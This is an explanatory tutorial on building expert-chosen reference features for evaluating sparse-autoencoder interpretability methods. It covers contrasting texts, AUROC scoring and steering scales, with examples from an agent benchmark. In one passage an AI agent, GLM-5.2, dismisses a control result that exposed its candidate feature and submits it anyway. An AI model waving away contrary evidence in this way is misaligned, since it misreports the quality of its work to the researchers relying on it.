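# Expert-curated reference features for judging interpretability methods

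## What a reference feature is and why one is needed

A reference feature is a standard for judging interpretability methods, which are techniques researchers use to try to understand what happens inside a neural network. Many of these methods start from a concept, a human idea stated in words such as "text in Portuguese" or "cats", and search a language model's internals for the part that represents it. In the methods discussed here, that part is a feature, one numbered entry in a long list of patterns that a second, smaller network has learned from the model. Nobody knows beforehand which feature is correct for a concept, so experts choose one in advance after testing it on contrasting texts and observing how it affects the model's writing. Researchers then compare a method's answer with this reference feature. A reference set consists of the reference features for several concepts, together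 with the texts, prompts and settings used to choose them. A discovery method is any procedure, human or automated, that takes a concept and returns a feature.

### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has an internal state *h*, a list of thousands of numbers. A single number in that list rarely has a single meaning. The usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents more concepts than the list has numbers by giving each concept a direction, which is a particular pattern across the whole list, and that these directions overlap.

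A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo the overlap. Its encoder turns *h* into a much longer list *z*, in which no value is negative and nearly all are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the state from that list:

$$\hat{h} = b_{dec} + \sum_{f} z_f \, d_f$$

The direction $d_f$ of feature *f* is a list of numbers as long as *h*, and the feature's activation $z_f$ sets how much of that direction goes into the sum. Once training ends, the bias $b_{dec}$ and the directions are the same for every token, and only the activations change. An SAE's dictionary is the list of all the features it has learned.

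To get an activation, the encoder takes a weighted sum of the numbers in *h*, adds a constant, and sets the result to zero if it is too small. Training adjusts the weights to reduce both the squared difference between *h* and the rebuilt state and the number of active features, multiplied by a coefficient that sets how heavily each one counts. Nothing in this objective refers to meaning, and training uses no labels for concepts such as Portuguese or cats. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) therefore call the learned entries "latents", to distinguish them from any conceptual features the model itself may have. Most authors use "feature" for both, which makes it easy to assume that the model has a feature because the SAE has an entry for it.

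A direction can also go back into the model. In steering, the researcher adds it to the internal state while the model is writing,

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \, d_f$$

and the later layers carry on from the altered state. The number α is the steering scale. A variant, which Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, illustrate with a "cats" feature, raises the feature's activation inside the SAE and puts the rebuilt state in place of the original. Steering can subtract as well. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a model that slipped into Chinese while answering an English prompt; suppressing one strongly active Chinese-language feature, number 6159, removed the stray text.

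### Gemma Scope, Neuronpedia and SAEScientist-Bench

Training SAEs takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use published ones. Gemma Scope is Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. The main release has more than 400 SAEs and over 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. Neuronpedia is a public website that catalogues features from such collections. On its *Gemma-2-9B-IT* page, visitors can choose an SAE, enter a feature number, open that feature's dashboard, or search the written explanations for a word.

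*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a reference set built on these two resources to test whether AI agents can find features on their own. The features come from Gemma Scope's dictionaries for layers 9 and 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT, a nine-billion-parameter model tuned to follow instructions. Each dictionary has 131,072 features. The 20 tasks cover 17 concepts: six languages, several kinds of document such as job postings and weather forecasts, and a few subjects such as cats and archaeological excavation. Three concepts (earnings reports, portfolio allocation and tax filing) have a task at each layer. Each task has one reference feature, which the benchmark calls "Expert". An agent receives a description of the concept, sends its own texts to the SAE, reads the activations, and submits a single feature number.

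### Why a language model has no answer key

Image recognition can be tested against labelled photographs. Testing an interpretability method the same way would require a list of the directions that the model really uses, with the meaning of each. No developer can supply this list, because training produced the directions and nobody wrote them down. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) says that the field ranks sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by proxies because a model's "true features" are unknown.

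Researchers can build an answer key by choosing a model's features themselves, but this limits what they can test. Chanin uses a synthetic model whose internal states are sums of 16,384 directions fixed in advance, so Chanin can count how many of them an SAE recovers. But because those directions are random vectors with no meaning in words, Chanin could not check the two metrics that need real language. More generally, *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) notes that toy models with known features may not resemble real ones, while researchers already understand the inner workings of only a few real tasks.

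Reconstruction error is the easiest proxy to obtain, since training already minimises it. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give a thought experiment against relying on it. A dictionary with infinitely many entries, exactly one of them active at a time, could give every possible state its own entry. It would then reconstruct every state perfectly but explain nothing.

The problem also occurs away from the limit. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial states from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time, and trained four types of SAE with dictionaries of exactly the right size. When some directions were common and others rare, as in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variance in the states. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered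 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were common ones. A dictionary with respectable reconstruction may therefore have no good entry for a rare concept, in which case experts assembling a reference set can't find one, however careful they are.

A plausible label is weak evidence too. In automatic labelling, a language model reads the texts on which a feature fires most strongly and writes a short description, and a scoring step checks whether the description predicts firing on new texts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this to SAEs for language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to SAEs for the same models with random weights. The scores were similar in many settings, although a random network has learned nothing. Its features tended to fire on one or a few specific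 tokens, which makes them easy to describe correctly. Korznikov and colleagues got a comparable result on trained models when they held parts of the SAE at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automatic labelling, against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

A search that Tan and colleagues recorded shows how a single feature can be mislabeled. On a sentence about a cat sleeping on a windowsill, two features of the layer-9 dictionary respond almost equally: number 19127 has an activation of 32.92, and number 62610, the Expert feature, has 30.96. Someone who read only sentences about pets would label both "cat" and might well prefer 19127. But 19127 responds to the letters c-a-t. Its activation is 44.00 on "Copycat killer" and 24.54 on "Catalytic converter", while the activation of 62610 falls to 1.27 on the first phrase and zero on the second.

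An expert's choice is a judgement backed by tests of this sort, and other experts could dispute it, so it does not supply the missing answer key. But it gives researchers a fixed reference and a record of how it was chosen. They can set two discovery methods the same task, and when a method disagrees with the expert, they can go back to particular texts and see why.

### Three meanings of "the right feature"

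Whether feature 62610 is the right one for cats depends on what the feature is supposed to do. It could be meant to fire when the text is about cats, to make the model write about cats, or to be what the model uses when it reads or writes about cats. A feature can do one of these without the others, and each needs a different kind of test.

**Firing on the concept.** Researchers record the feature's activations on positive texts, which express the concept; hard negatives, which resemble the positive texts but lack the concept; and neutral texts, which are unrelated. The feature's selectivity is how well its activations separate the positive texts from the other two kinds. It is often summarised as AUROC, the share of pairs of one positive and one non-positive text in which the positive text activates the feature more. This evidence is observational, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability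 Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets out what observation can support, using a model's refusals of harmful requests as an example. If activations at a layer predict refusal, then refusal can be decoded from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, since something earlier in the network could be causing both the activations and the refusal.

**Producing the concept.** This is tested by steering with the feature and examining what the model writes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features of two Gemma 2 models separately for how closely they match their input and how strongly they promote related words in the output. Features rarely scored high on both. One feature at layer 8 fired reliably on the word "primary", but under strong steering the model kept repeating "school", as if "primary" had just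 appeared in its input. Another, at layer 22, scored zero for input, yet steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Early layers contained mostly features like the "primary" one, and late layers mostly features that act on the output. An expert who chooses a feature by activation alone may therefore choose one that steers badly, especially in early layers.

Successful steering supports the claim that adding a particular direction at a particular strength changes the output on the prompts tested. Joshi and colleagues would not claim more than that.

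**Being what the model uses.** *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows with a small example that an edit can produce the right output without acting on what the model uses. A network turns an input number *x* into the state (*x*, 0, *x*) and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The second number is always zero and the first has no effect, so the output equals *x* and comes only from the third. An input of 1 gives the state (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). If we replace the position of (1, 0, 1) along the direction (1, 1, 0) with that of (5, 0, 5), the state becomes (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The edit changes the output through the second number, a dormant pathway that the network never uses on real inputs.

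Conversely, a model can represent information that its judgements do not depend on. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a finding by Konrad and colleagues that a simple linear readout can recover moral framing from a pretrained model's internal states, even though the framing has no measurable effect on the model's verdicts.

To test whether a model uses a feature, one can remove the feature, or change it by a natural amount, and check that later computation responds as it should. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) tested removal in GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model must work out which of two people receives an object. It studied fifteen features, each highly selective for one name. Switching off a feature weakened the model's preference for the matching name, so the features did contribute, but with all fifteen off the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly. The more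 selective features also tended to have smaller causal effects (a correlation of −0.56). This evidence comes from one small model and one task. Removal results can also be ambiguous, because a model with backup routes may still answer correctly without a feature it normally uses.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, used a stricter check. They trained models to track the state of a puzzle move by move, altered the internal record of the current state without changing the visible text, and tested whether the model applied the next move to the altered state. It did so in 80% of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. With ordinary steering in two language tasks, by contrast, the effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as large as the change that occurs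 naturally in the model, and edits of natural size had almost no effect. Those vectors came from averaged attention outputs, not from an SAE, but the same question about size applies to SAE steering. In SAEScientist-Bench, the Expert feature for Portuguese has activations of 14.4 to 25.4 on the benchmark's Portuguese sentences, while the steering scale is 160, about six to eleven times as large.

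SAEScientist-Bench measures when a feature activates and what steering with it does, but not whether the model itself uses the feature. Its Expert features are therefore candidate references for claims such as "this feature fires on Portuguese" and "steering with this feature makes the model write Portuguese". Showing that Gemma relies on them would take further experiments.

### What a reference set must record

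A list of feature numbers alone would be of little use to anyone else. The table gives the items a reference set needs, with the entries for the benchmark's Portuguese task.

| Item | Portuguese task in SAEScientist-Bench |
|---|---|
| Concept wording | "coherent grammatical Portuguese-language output", as the judge of steered answers receives it |
| Model | Gemma-2-9B-IT |
| Layer | 9 |
| Dictionary | Gemma Scope, 131,072 features |
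| Feature number | 41424 |
| Texts | 8 positive, 8 hard negatives, 4 neutral |
| Steering prompts | 20 instructions, such as explaining gravity to a ten-year-old |
| Steering scale | 160 |
| Who chose it, and how | The benchmark's curation procedure: retrieve candidates with 6 positive and 6 negative texts, then check them on the 20 texts above |

The wording of a concept can determine whether a feature's response counts as correct. One of the AI agents wrote an English passage about the Portuguese language, and feature 41424 responded to it at 33.67, compared with 20.96 for a passage written in Portuguese about a Sunday morning. The response to the English passage is correct if the concept is "Portuguese, as a language or a topic", but a mistake if it is "text written in Portuguese".

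A feature number only has meaning within its dictionary. The feature for earnings reports, for example, is number 131024 at layer 9 and 100747 at layer 20. The record has to name the exact dictionary, because Lieberum and colleagues released several SAEs for each combination of model, layer and size, differing in how many features are active at once. It should also include the texts, prompts and scale, because the verdict depends on them. A feature that looks selective when tested against neutral sentences may fail against "Copycat killer", and one that steers well at one scale may cause degeneration (output too repetitive or incoherent to use) at another.

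The last row of the table is the easiest to leave out. The Cat feature and its scale came from Neuronpedia's public steering preset, while the Portuguese feature came from the search that Tan and colleagues describe. A preset might favour features that make good demonstrations, while a search by text might favour features that fire cleanly. Nobody can check for this bias unless the set records, for each concept, who chose the feature and which texts they saw.

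## Writing contrasting texts and shortlisting candidate features

Nobody can read through 131,072 features one by one, so the expert starts by writing positive texts and hard negatives, then shortlists the features whose activations distinguish the two. The quality of the shortlist depends mostly on how good the hard negatives are.

### Deciding what counts

A name such as "cat" doesn't settle whether a lion or a sentence about fur counts. For each concept, Tan and colleagues wrote a defining phrase, a list of strong evidence and a list of evidence that is not enough. They wrote these lists for the language model that grades steered answers, so the wording describes what Gemma should produce, but the same boundaries can guide the choice of test texts.

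| Concept | Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | Naming a cat or another feline; several specific signs together, such as purring, a litter box or a calico coat | "Fur", "tail", "owner" or "mysterious" on their own |
| Portuguese | Connected, grammatical Portuguese through most of the answer | Portuguese names and places, borrowed words, Spanish or Italian text |
| Clinical symptoms | One patient's complaints, with their onset, severity or accompanying symptoms | General talk about health, how a hospital runs, medical terms without an account of a patient's symptoms |

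The right-hand column is more useful to a text writer because each entry can become a hard negative. The lists for German and Latin exclude English text about the language, but the list for Portuguese does not mention it. The Portuguese test texts still treat English discussion of the language as a hard negative, so the text writer worked from a slightly stricter definition than the judge.

### Removing one rival explanation at a time

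A feature that responds to eight Portuguese sentences might represent Portuguese, or it might respond to Romance languages in general, to Portugal as a subject, or to a few common words. A hard negative tests one of these alternative explanations by keeping the property it proposes and removing the concept.

The benchmark's eight positive sentences for Portuguese cover unrelated subjects, including a train, a novel, battery research and making coffee. One is a question and one is an instruction, so they share neither a topic nor a sentence type. The table lists six of the eight hard negatives, each with the rival it can remove. It also gives the activation of feature 41424, the Expert feature, whose lowest activation on a positive sentence is 14.4.

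| Rival explanation | Hard negative | Activation of 41424 |
|---|---|---|
| Any neighbouring language | "El tren llegará a la estación dentro de veinte minutos." | 0.0 |
| Any neighbouring language | "Il treno arriverà alla stazione tra venti minuti." | 0.0 |
| Portugal as a topic | "The Portuguese delegation arrived in Lisbon for the annual summit." | 0.9 |
| The language as a topic | "Portuguese grammar was discussed entirely in English." | 3.2 |
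| Well-known Portuguese words | "Lisboa, fado, obrigado, pastel appeared on the vocabulary sheet." | 4.9 |
| Portuguese function words and spelling | "Uma is a Portuguese article, and não expresses negation." | 13.0 |

The Spanish and Italian sentences are translations of one of the positive sentences, about a train that will arrive in twenty minutes. Because the meaning is the same, any difference in activation must come from the language. For other concepts, the look-alikes are different. For cats they are words that share the spelling, and for symptom reports they are documents in the same format.

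Neutral texts help identify features that respond to nearly anything. The benchmark uses four English sentences, about a lakeside trail, a warranty, an orchestra and measuring flour. Feature 68458, which three of the ten AI agents submitted for Portuguese in the same round of runs, averages 3.9 on the Portuguese sentences and 3.2 on these four.

One or two texts per rival is weak evidence. Feature 41424 passes all eight hard negatives, though one only narrowly (13.0 against 14.4), but it did less well on texts that the agents wrote themselves. It reached 23.08 on a bare list of Portuguese words, more than the 20.96 it had on the passage that supplied most of them. It reached 45.58 on a French passage about Brazil, but only 10.02 on a Portuguese sentence in the same test. Yet it stayed at 0.00 on an English passage about Portugal's beaches and wine. An expert who had happened to write about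 Brazil in French might well have rejected this feature.

Writing hard negatives by hand is slow. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering with them, automates the work for sets of 500 concepts. A language model lists phrases related to a concept, keeps those with more than one meaning, and picks a meaning unrelated to the concept. It then writes a text that uses the phrase in that sense. For cats, "litter" would qualify, since it also means rubbish on a street. This method takes little human effort and catches features that respond to a word regardless of its meaning. But it wouldn't produce a Spanish translation or a symptom-free medical record, so an expert still has to think about languages and formats.

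### What happens without hard negatives

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined a contrast that many researchers had used, between texts that reason step by step and ordinary web text. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated the two kinds of text, then inserted a few of the tokens that most activate each feature into the web text. If a feature represented reasoning, a stray "wait" or "therefore" should have made little difference, but between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination, became significantly more active. These percentages include small effects and use the strongest result from several ways of inserting the tokens, so the lower end of the range deserves more weight than the upper.

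The language model Gemini 3 Pro then wrote counterexamples for 248 of the surviving features, over as many as ten rounds. For every feature, it found text without reasoning that activated the feature and paraphrases of reasoning text that did not. Some features responded to openers such as "Let's break down", others to textbook phrases such as "We are given". This is a severe test, and reasoning may have no single feature. A feature for Portuguese is easier to find. But the token insertions alone show that a large contrast can mostly retrieve phrasing that tends to accompany a concept.

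Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this from SAEs. They write the model's state on a reasoning text as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is a fixed direction for some recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and *g* is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, spread at random over *k* − 1 other directions. The SAE pays a penalty λ for each unit of activation. That costs the cue only λ/2 of its activation. The varied part, however, consists of many small activations, and the penalty sets most of them to zero. The expected share of its energy (its squared size) that survives is at most

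$$\Psi(u) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

With λ/b = 0.4, no more than 48% survives when the variation covers 25 directions, 5% when it covers 100, and 0.3% when it covers 225. This idealised model assumes a perfect dictionary and accounts only for the penalty. Still, it predicts that when a simple cue accompanies a complicated concept, the cue gets the clean feature, and a search without hard negatives will return that feature.

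### Retrieving a shortlist

Where no public preset existed, Tan and colleagues retrieved candidates with six positive and six negative texts, then checked them on eight positive texts, eight hard negatives and four neutral texts. Some arithmetic shows why a second round with fresh texts is worth having. If a feature's activations came in random order, it would place all six positive texts above all six negatives once in 924 tries. A dictionary of 131,072 such features would contain about 140 that passed by luck. Eight positive texts against twelve controls is much harder, with odds of one in 125,970, so almost none of those 140 would pass again. Real features are silent on most texts, which makes the figures only rough. And more texts don't help against a cue that runs through both rounds, so an expert gains more from one well-aimed hard negative than from ten extra neutral sentences. (The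 benchmark also uses the twenty checking texts to score the agents, which is a separate problem.)

Listing the features with the highest activations on a positive text is the simplest way to retrieve candidates, but it works badly because many features activate strongly on almost every text. Feature 41424 ranks 13th in the dictionary on average over the eight Portuguese sentences. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the agents, listed the 80 strongest features on each of eight Portuguese passages, and the feature it eventually chose, 49607, was on none of the lists. When it listed the 500 strongest instead, 49607 appeared on nine of twelve lists.

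The usual remedy is to subtract. Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2025), in *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, take each feature's mean activation on texts about the concept, $\bar b_{\text{concept},i}$, and its mean on general texts, $\bar b_{\text{general},i}$, and compute

$$s_i = \frac{\max(\bar b_{\text{concept},i} - \bar b_{\text{general},i},\, 0)}{\max_j \max(\bar b_{\text{concept},j} - \bar b_{\text{general},j},\, 0)}$$

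The subtraction lowers the scores of features that are active everywhere. Clipping at zero discards features that are stronger on general text, and the division gives the top feature a score of 1, so scores for different topics share a scale. The concept texts were up to 200 medical, financial or legal passages, and the general texts were 200 Wikipedia excerpts.

General text contains few passages that have a concept's cues but not the concept itself, so the score can't separate the two unless the expert adds such passages (hard negatives) to the subtracted group. Joshi, Cintas and Speakman exclude any feature that fewer than 20 of the general texts activate, because estimates for rarely active features are unreliable. This rule is sensible for broad topics like medicine, but it could fail badly for Portuguese, because a clean Portuguese feature would hardly ever fire on English Wikipedia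 and would be excluded.

Features can also be ranked by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares yes-or-no predictions with the true labels and runs from −1 to 1. Using it requires a threshold above which a feature counts as active. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark on recovering concepts, uses this score and keeps the 16 best features for each concept, which is a reasonable length for a shortlist that a person will check.

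### Searching the labels instead

Instead of contrasting texts, an expert could search the features' automatic labels, for example by typing "cat" into the search box on Neuronpedia. *Qwen-Scope* describes these as the two main approaches to finding features, with contrasting texts starting from the concept and label search starting from the features. A label search takes seconds and needs no texts, but it inherits every mistake in the labels.

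The concept detection experiments in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) allow a direct comparison of two ways to choose SAE features, using the test texts of Wu and colleagues and layer 20 of a small Gemma model. Features matched to concepts by their labels had a mean AUROC of 0.75, while features picked from an SAE dictionary with the help of labelled example texts reached 0.911. The gap is striking because the concepts in this test came from feature labels, so many labelled features were poor at detecting even texts written to match their own descriptions.

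Searching by label can also miss a good candidate. One feature in the bottom layer of a Gemma 2 model had an automatic label about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, tested it on contrasting prompts and found that informal French activated it. The label was based on texts that happened to be French people discussing computers, so a search of the labels for "French" would have missed the feature.

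*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, sensibly treats Neuronpedia's feature labels as a cross-check and not as ground truth. If contrasting texts suggest that a feature represents cats but its label is "legal citations", the expert should recheck both the texts and the label.

### Letting an agent propose candidates

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando automated the search from texts. A user asks in plain language for, say, features related to Spanish, and a component called FeatureFinder does the following:

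1. It takes a set of prompts sorted into groups, such as one group per language, and records the activation of every feature on every prompt.
2. It rescales the activations so that a few very large ones don't dominate, and clusters prompts with similar activations.
3. For each group and each feature, it tests whether activations inside the group rank higher than those outside. It corrects for the huge number of tests and also demands a minimum difference, because with enough prompts even a trivial difference becomes significant.
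4. A language model screens the survivors and drops those that look irrelevant or unspecific.

The last step, screening, removes nearly all the candidates. It kept 18 of the 2,453 candidates that the statistics returned for Romance languages, and 6 of 3,394 for Semitic languages. Across the five language families, between 0.2% and 4.0% survived. A second component then writes hypotheses about a surviving feature and tests each on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls, revising the hypothesis when a text gives the wrong result.

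Marin-Llobet and Ferrando made one small comparison of such an agent with human experts, on individual neurons of a model trained on Python code, without an SAE. Earlier researchers had spent about a day identifying four neurons involved in closing quotation marks. The agent found two of them in under two minutes. One of the neurons it missed fires on both single and double quotes, and could not stand out because the agent had put the two kinds in separate groups.

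FeatureFinder needs prompts that somebody has already sorted into groups, and it can only find features that distinguish those groups. The agents in SAEScientist-Bench instead write their own texts, send up to 64 at a time, and ask for either the strongest features or the activations of particular candidates. The quality of their shortlist therefore depends on the texts they choose to write.

### Eliminating candidates: cats and patient histories

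In Claude Opus 5's search for a cat feature, feature 19127 failed because it also activated strongly on the look-alikes "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter". On the sentence about a cat on a windowsill, it was the strongest feature in the whole dictionary, at 32.92, and the Expert feature, 62610, came third, at 30.96. The mean activation on the two look-alikes was 34.27 for 19127 and 0.64 for 62610. Subtracting these means gives 19127 a negative result, which is clipped to a score of 0, and gives 62610 a score of about 30.3.

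Feature 2662, from the same dictionary, misses part of the concept:

| Text | Activation of 2662 | Activation of 62610 |
|---|---|---|
| Twitching whiskers, pouncing on a laser dot | 43.83 | 27.17 |
| A soft purr, tortoiseshell markings | 5.49 | 45.92 |

Hard negatives alone would not expose this gap, because it appears on a positive text: feature 2662 barely activates on the one about purring and markings. An expert who wrote eight sentences about cats chasing things might have preferred 2662, so the positive texts need as much variety as the negatives.

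A hard negative can rule out a feature without showing what the feature does represent. Tan and colleagues conclude that 19127 only detects the letters "cat". But another agent, Kimi K3, came across the same feature while searching layer 9 for Portuguese, and measured 35.33 on an English passage about buying fruit at a market and 39.75 on a Spanish translation. Rejecting 19127 was right, but neither passage contains those letters, so spelling is at most part of the explanation.

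Formats are harder to control for than spelling. For example, when GLM-5.2 searched for a clinical-symptom feature at layer 20, it wrote two symptom reports, one about headaches and one about a sore throat, and a sensible range of controls. Texts on hospital scheduling and on how a drug works showed that one candidate fired on anything medical. The sore throat report showed that another responded only to the headache. A customer's complaint about a damaged parcel, phrased like a symptom report and including a rating out of ten, showed that a third responded to the format.

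The candidate that passed all of these still reached 70.25 on one last control, a patient history of a 55-year-old accountant that covered his family, his drinking, his allergies and his father's death but mentioned no symptoms. The feature most likely responds to the way doctors write about patients. GLM-5.2 had written a text that could reveal this, but it dismissed the result as negligible and submitted the feature.

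Activating on a control does not by itself disqualify a feature. Averaged over the 20 tasks, the Expert features have some activation on 61% of the hard negatives. The expert needs to know whether a control activates the feature as much as the positive texts do, which requires a measure that compares them directly.

### Computing AUROC

The benchmark's measure is AUROC, the share of pairs that the positive text wins, with a tie counted as half a win. Write $A(x)$ for the feature's activation on text *x*, *p* for a positive text and *c* for a control, which can be a hard negative or a neutral text. Then

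$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{p}\sum_{c}\Big(\mathbf{1}[A(p)>A(c)] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[A(p)=A(c)]\Big)$$

This measure is equivalent to the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. *PEAK* (2026) uses this interpretation when it tests single SAE features in an image generator. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is what guessing would give. The ranking test in FeatureFinder is also based on counting the pairs in which the positive example scores higher.

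For example, Claude Opus 4.8 submitted feature 27283 for Portuguese. Its activations on the eight positive sentences are 9.4, 11.3, 9.6, 8.3, 15.1, 9.0, 8.3 and 10.4. Pairing each of these with each of the twelve controls gives 8 × 12 = 96 pairs. Eleven controls have activations of 6.7 or less, lower than any positive sentence. The twelfth, the English sentence about "uma" and "não", has an activation of 9.4, which is higher than the two positive sentences at 8.3 and the one at 9.0. The train sentence also rounds to 9.4, but its unrounded activation must be slightly lower than the control's, because only that gives the published result. The positive sentence therefore has the higher activation in 92 of the 96 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.958.

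The benchmark then stretches the upper half of the scale so that guessing earns nothing:

$$\text{Activation score} = 100 \times \max(0,\; 2\,\text{AUROC} - 1)$$

Feature 27283 scores 91.7 on this measure. All four lost pairs involve the same control sentence, and without it the feature would have a perfect score. With so few texts, one lost pair lowers the score by about two points, and a control that outranked every positive sentence would lower it by almost 17.

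AUROC depends only on the order of the activations and the retrieval score mainly on their size, so the two can rank different features first. The next table shows both scores for four features on the benchmark's Portuguese texts. The neutral sentences serve as general text, and the largest difference among the four features is set to 1.

| Feature | Mean on positive texts | Mean on neutral texts | Retrieval score | AUROC |
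|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41424 (Expert) | 18.5 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 27283 | 10.2 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.958 |
| 49607 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.29 | 1.000 |
| 114418 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 0.22 | 0.708 |

Feature 49607 separates the texts perfectly, but its retrieval score is only about half that of feature 27283, which separates them imperfectly. An expert who kept only the features with the largest mean difference could therefore miss a very selective feature because its activations are small. But AUROC does not measure how far apart the positive and control texts are. Feature 41424 has an AUROC of 1.000 even though its weakest positive text is only 1.4 above its strongest control.

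Researchers can also skip the retrieval score and rank the entire dictionary by AUROC. *D-Scope* (2026) does this for an image generator. It picks the feature that best separates images people labelled as nude from the rest, then tests that feature on held-out images.

### Averaging the three strongest tokens

An SAE gives one activation per token, so $A(x)$ must reduce a whole text to a single number. The obvious choice is the highest activation on any token. Wu and colleagues use it, as do Ma and colleagues, who point out that it depends little on text length. An average over all tokens would dilute a strong response in a long text.

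The weakness of the peak is that one odd token can decide the result. Feature 49607 fires on three tokens of the Portuguese sentence "Guarde uma cópia do documento em um lugar seguro", with activations no higher than 2.96. It fires on only one token of the vocabulary control, an English sentence that lists words such as "fado" and "obrigado", but its activation there is 5.56, so the English sentence has the higher peak.

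Tan and colleagues therefore average the three highest activations in each text, leaving out special tokens such as the one that marks the start. The English sentence's score falls to 5.56 ÷ 3 = 1.85, because two of its three values are zero. The Portuguese sentence's score falls only to 2.60. The feature's AUROC over all 96 pairs rises from 0.969, which is three lost pairs, to 1.000. For feature 27283, it rises from 0.927 to 0.958. *D-Scope* does the same for images, averaging a feature's strongest responses over a fixed number of image patches.

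This evidence comes from two features on one task, Portuguese, which suits averaging because the whole of a Portuguese sentence is in Portuguese. Averaging works less well for a concept that appears in only one word. If a long sentence mentions a cat once and the feature fires only on that token, averaging over three tokens cuts the activation to a third, as it does for a stray loanword. Text length can also matter. Feature 49607 has an activation of 1.01 on "Obrigado." alone and 8.48 on a full sentence of thanks about a project finished on time, though the longer text also adds content. An expert who averages over three tokens should therefore write positive texts in which the concept occupies at least three tokens, and keep the controls to a similar length.

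## Confirming a candidate by steering the model

A feature that separates the contrasting texts must also pass a steering test. The expert uses it to steer the model on prompts unrelated to the concept, such as a request for an email or an explanation of gravity, and checks whether the concept appears in the answers. Unlike recording activations, steering is an experiment, because the expert changes one thing inside the model and compares the answers with and without the change. The result still depends on the method and strength of the intervention and on who grades the answers.

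### Adding a direction or fixing an activation

The simpler method adds the same amount of the feature's direction, $\alpha\,d_f$, to the model's state at every token. Tan and colleagues use this one. The alternative is to fix the feature's activation at a chosen value *c*. If the feature's own activation on a token is $z_f$, fixing amounts to

$$h \leftarrow h + (c - z_f)\, d_f$$

When the feature is inactive, $z_f$ is zero, and the two methods have the same effect if *c* equals α. They differ once the model begins to write about the concept, because the feature then activates on its own. Adding applies the full steering amount on top of that activation, while fixing adds only the difference between that activation and the set value.

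Fixing a feature's activation became widely known through Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude Sonnet that Anthropic put online for 24 hours in May 2024 and that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025) tried to reproduce it with an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a feature for the Eiffel Tower. Adding the feature's direction worked best at a scale of 8.5. The feature's highest recorded activation on ordinary text was 4.77, so adding 8.5 when the feature is already that active brings the total to about 13. In this model, scales above 10 mostly produced gibberish. Fixing the activation at 8.5 keeps the total at 8.5 however active the feature already is. In Louapre's comparison, fixing made the model mention the tower more often without making the text less fluent.

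That result covers one concept in one model. Louapre notes that Wu and colleagues found adding more effective in Gemma models, so adding is the better-supported choice for a reference set built on Gemma. For other models, the expert has to try both.

A reference set should give the steering formula as well as the method's name, because the same name can refer to different operations. "Clamping" usually means fixing an activation, but *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes it as increasing the feature's output by a multiple of its original value.

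### The narrow range of useful scales

Louapre tested the Eiffel Tower feature at scales from 0 to 14, on 50 prompts each. Below 5, the answers hardly changed. Between 5 and 10, the tower began to appear in the answers, but fluency fell sharply. At higher scales, the model repeated the letter "E". The useful range was about 7 to 9, roughly half the typical size of the model's state at that layer.

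Even within this range, the right scale depended on the prompt. At a scale of 8, the model described itself as a large metal structure when asked who it was, but steering had no obvious effect when it was asked for business ideas. At 11, it clearly mentioned the tower in response to the business prompt but wrote gibberish when asked who it was.

With the steering scale set to 8.5, the model answered 400 further prompts, and a language model graded each answer from 0 to 2. The answers averaged 1.03 for mentioning the Eiffel Tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. Simply instructing the model to mention the tower gave better results on all three. Steering with eight Eiffel Tower features at once, in four layers, helped only slightly.

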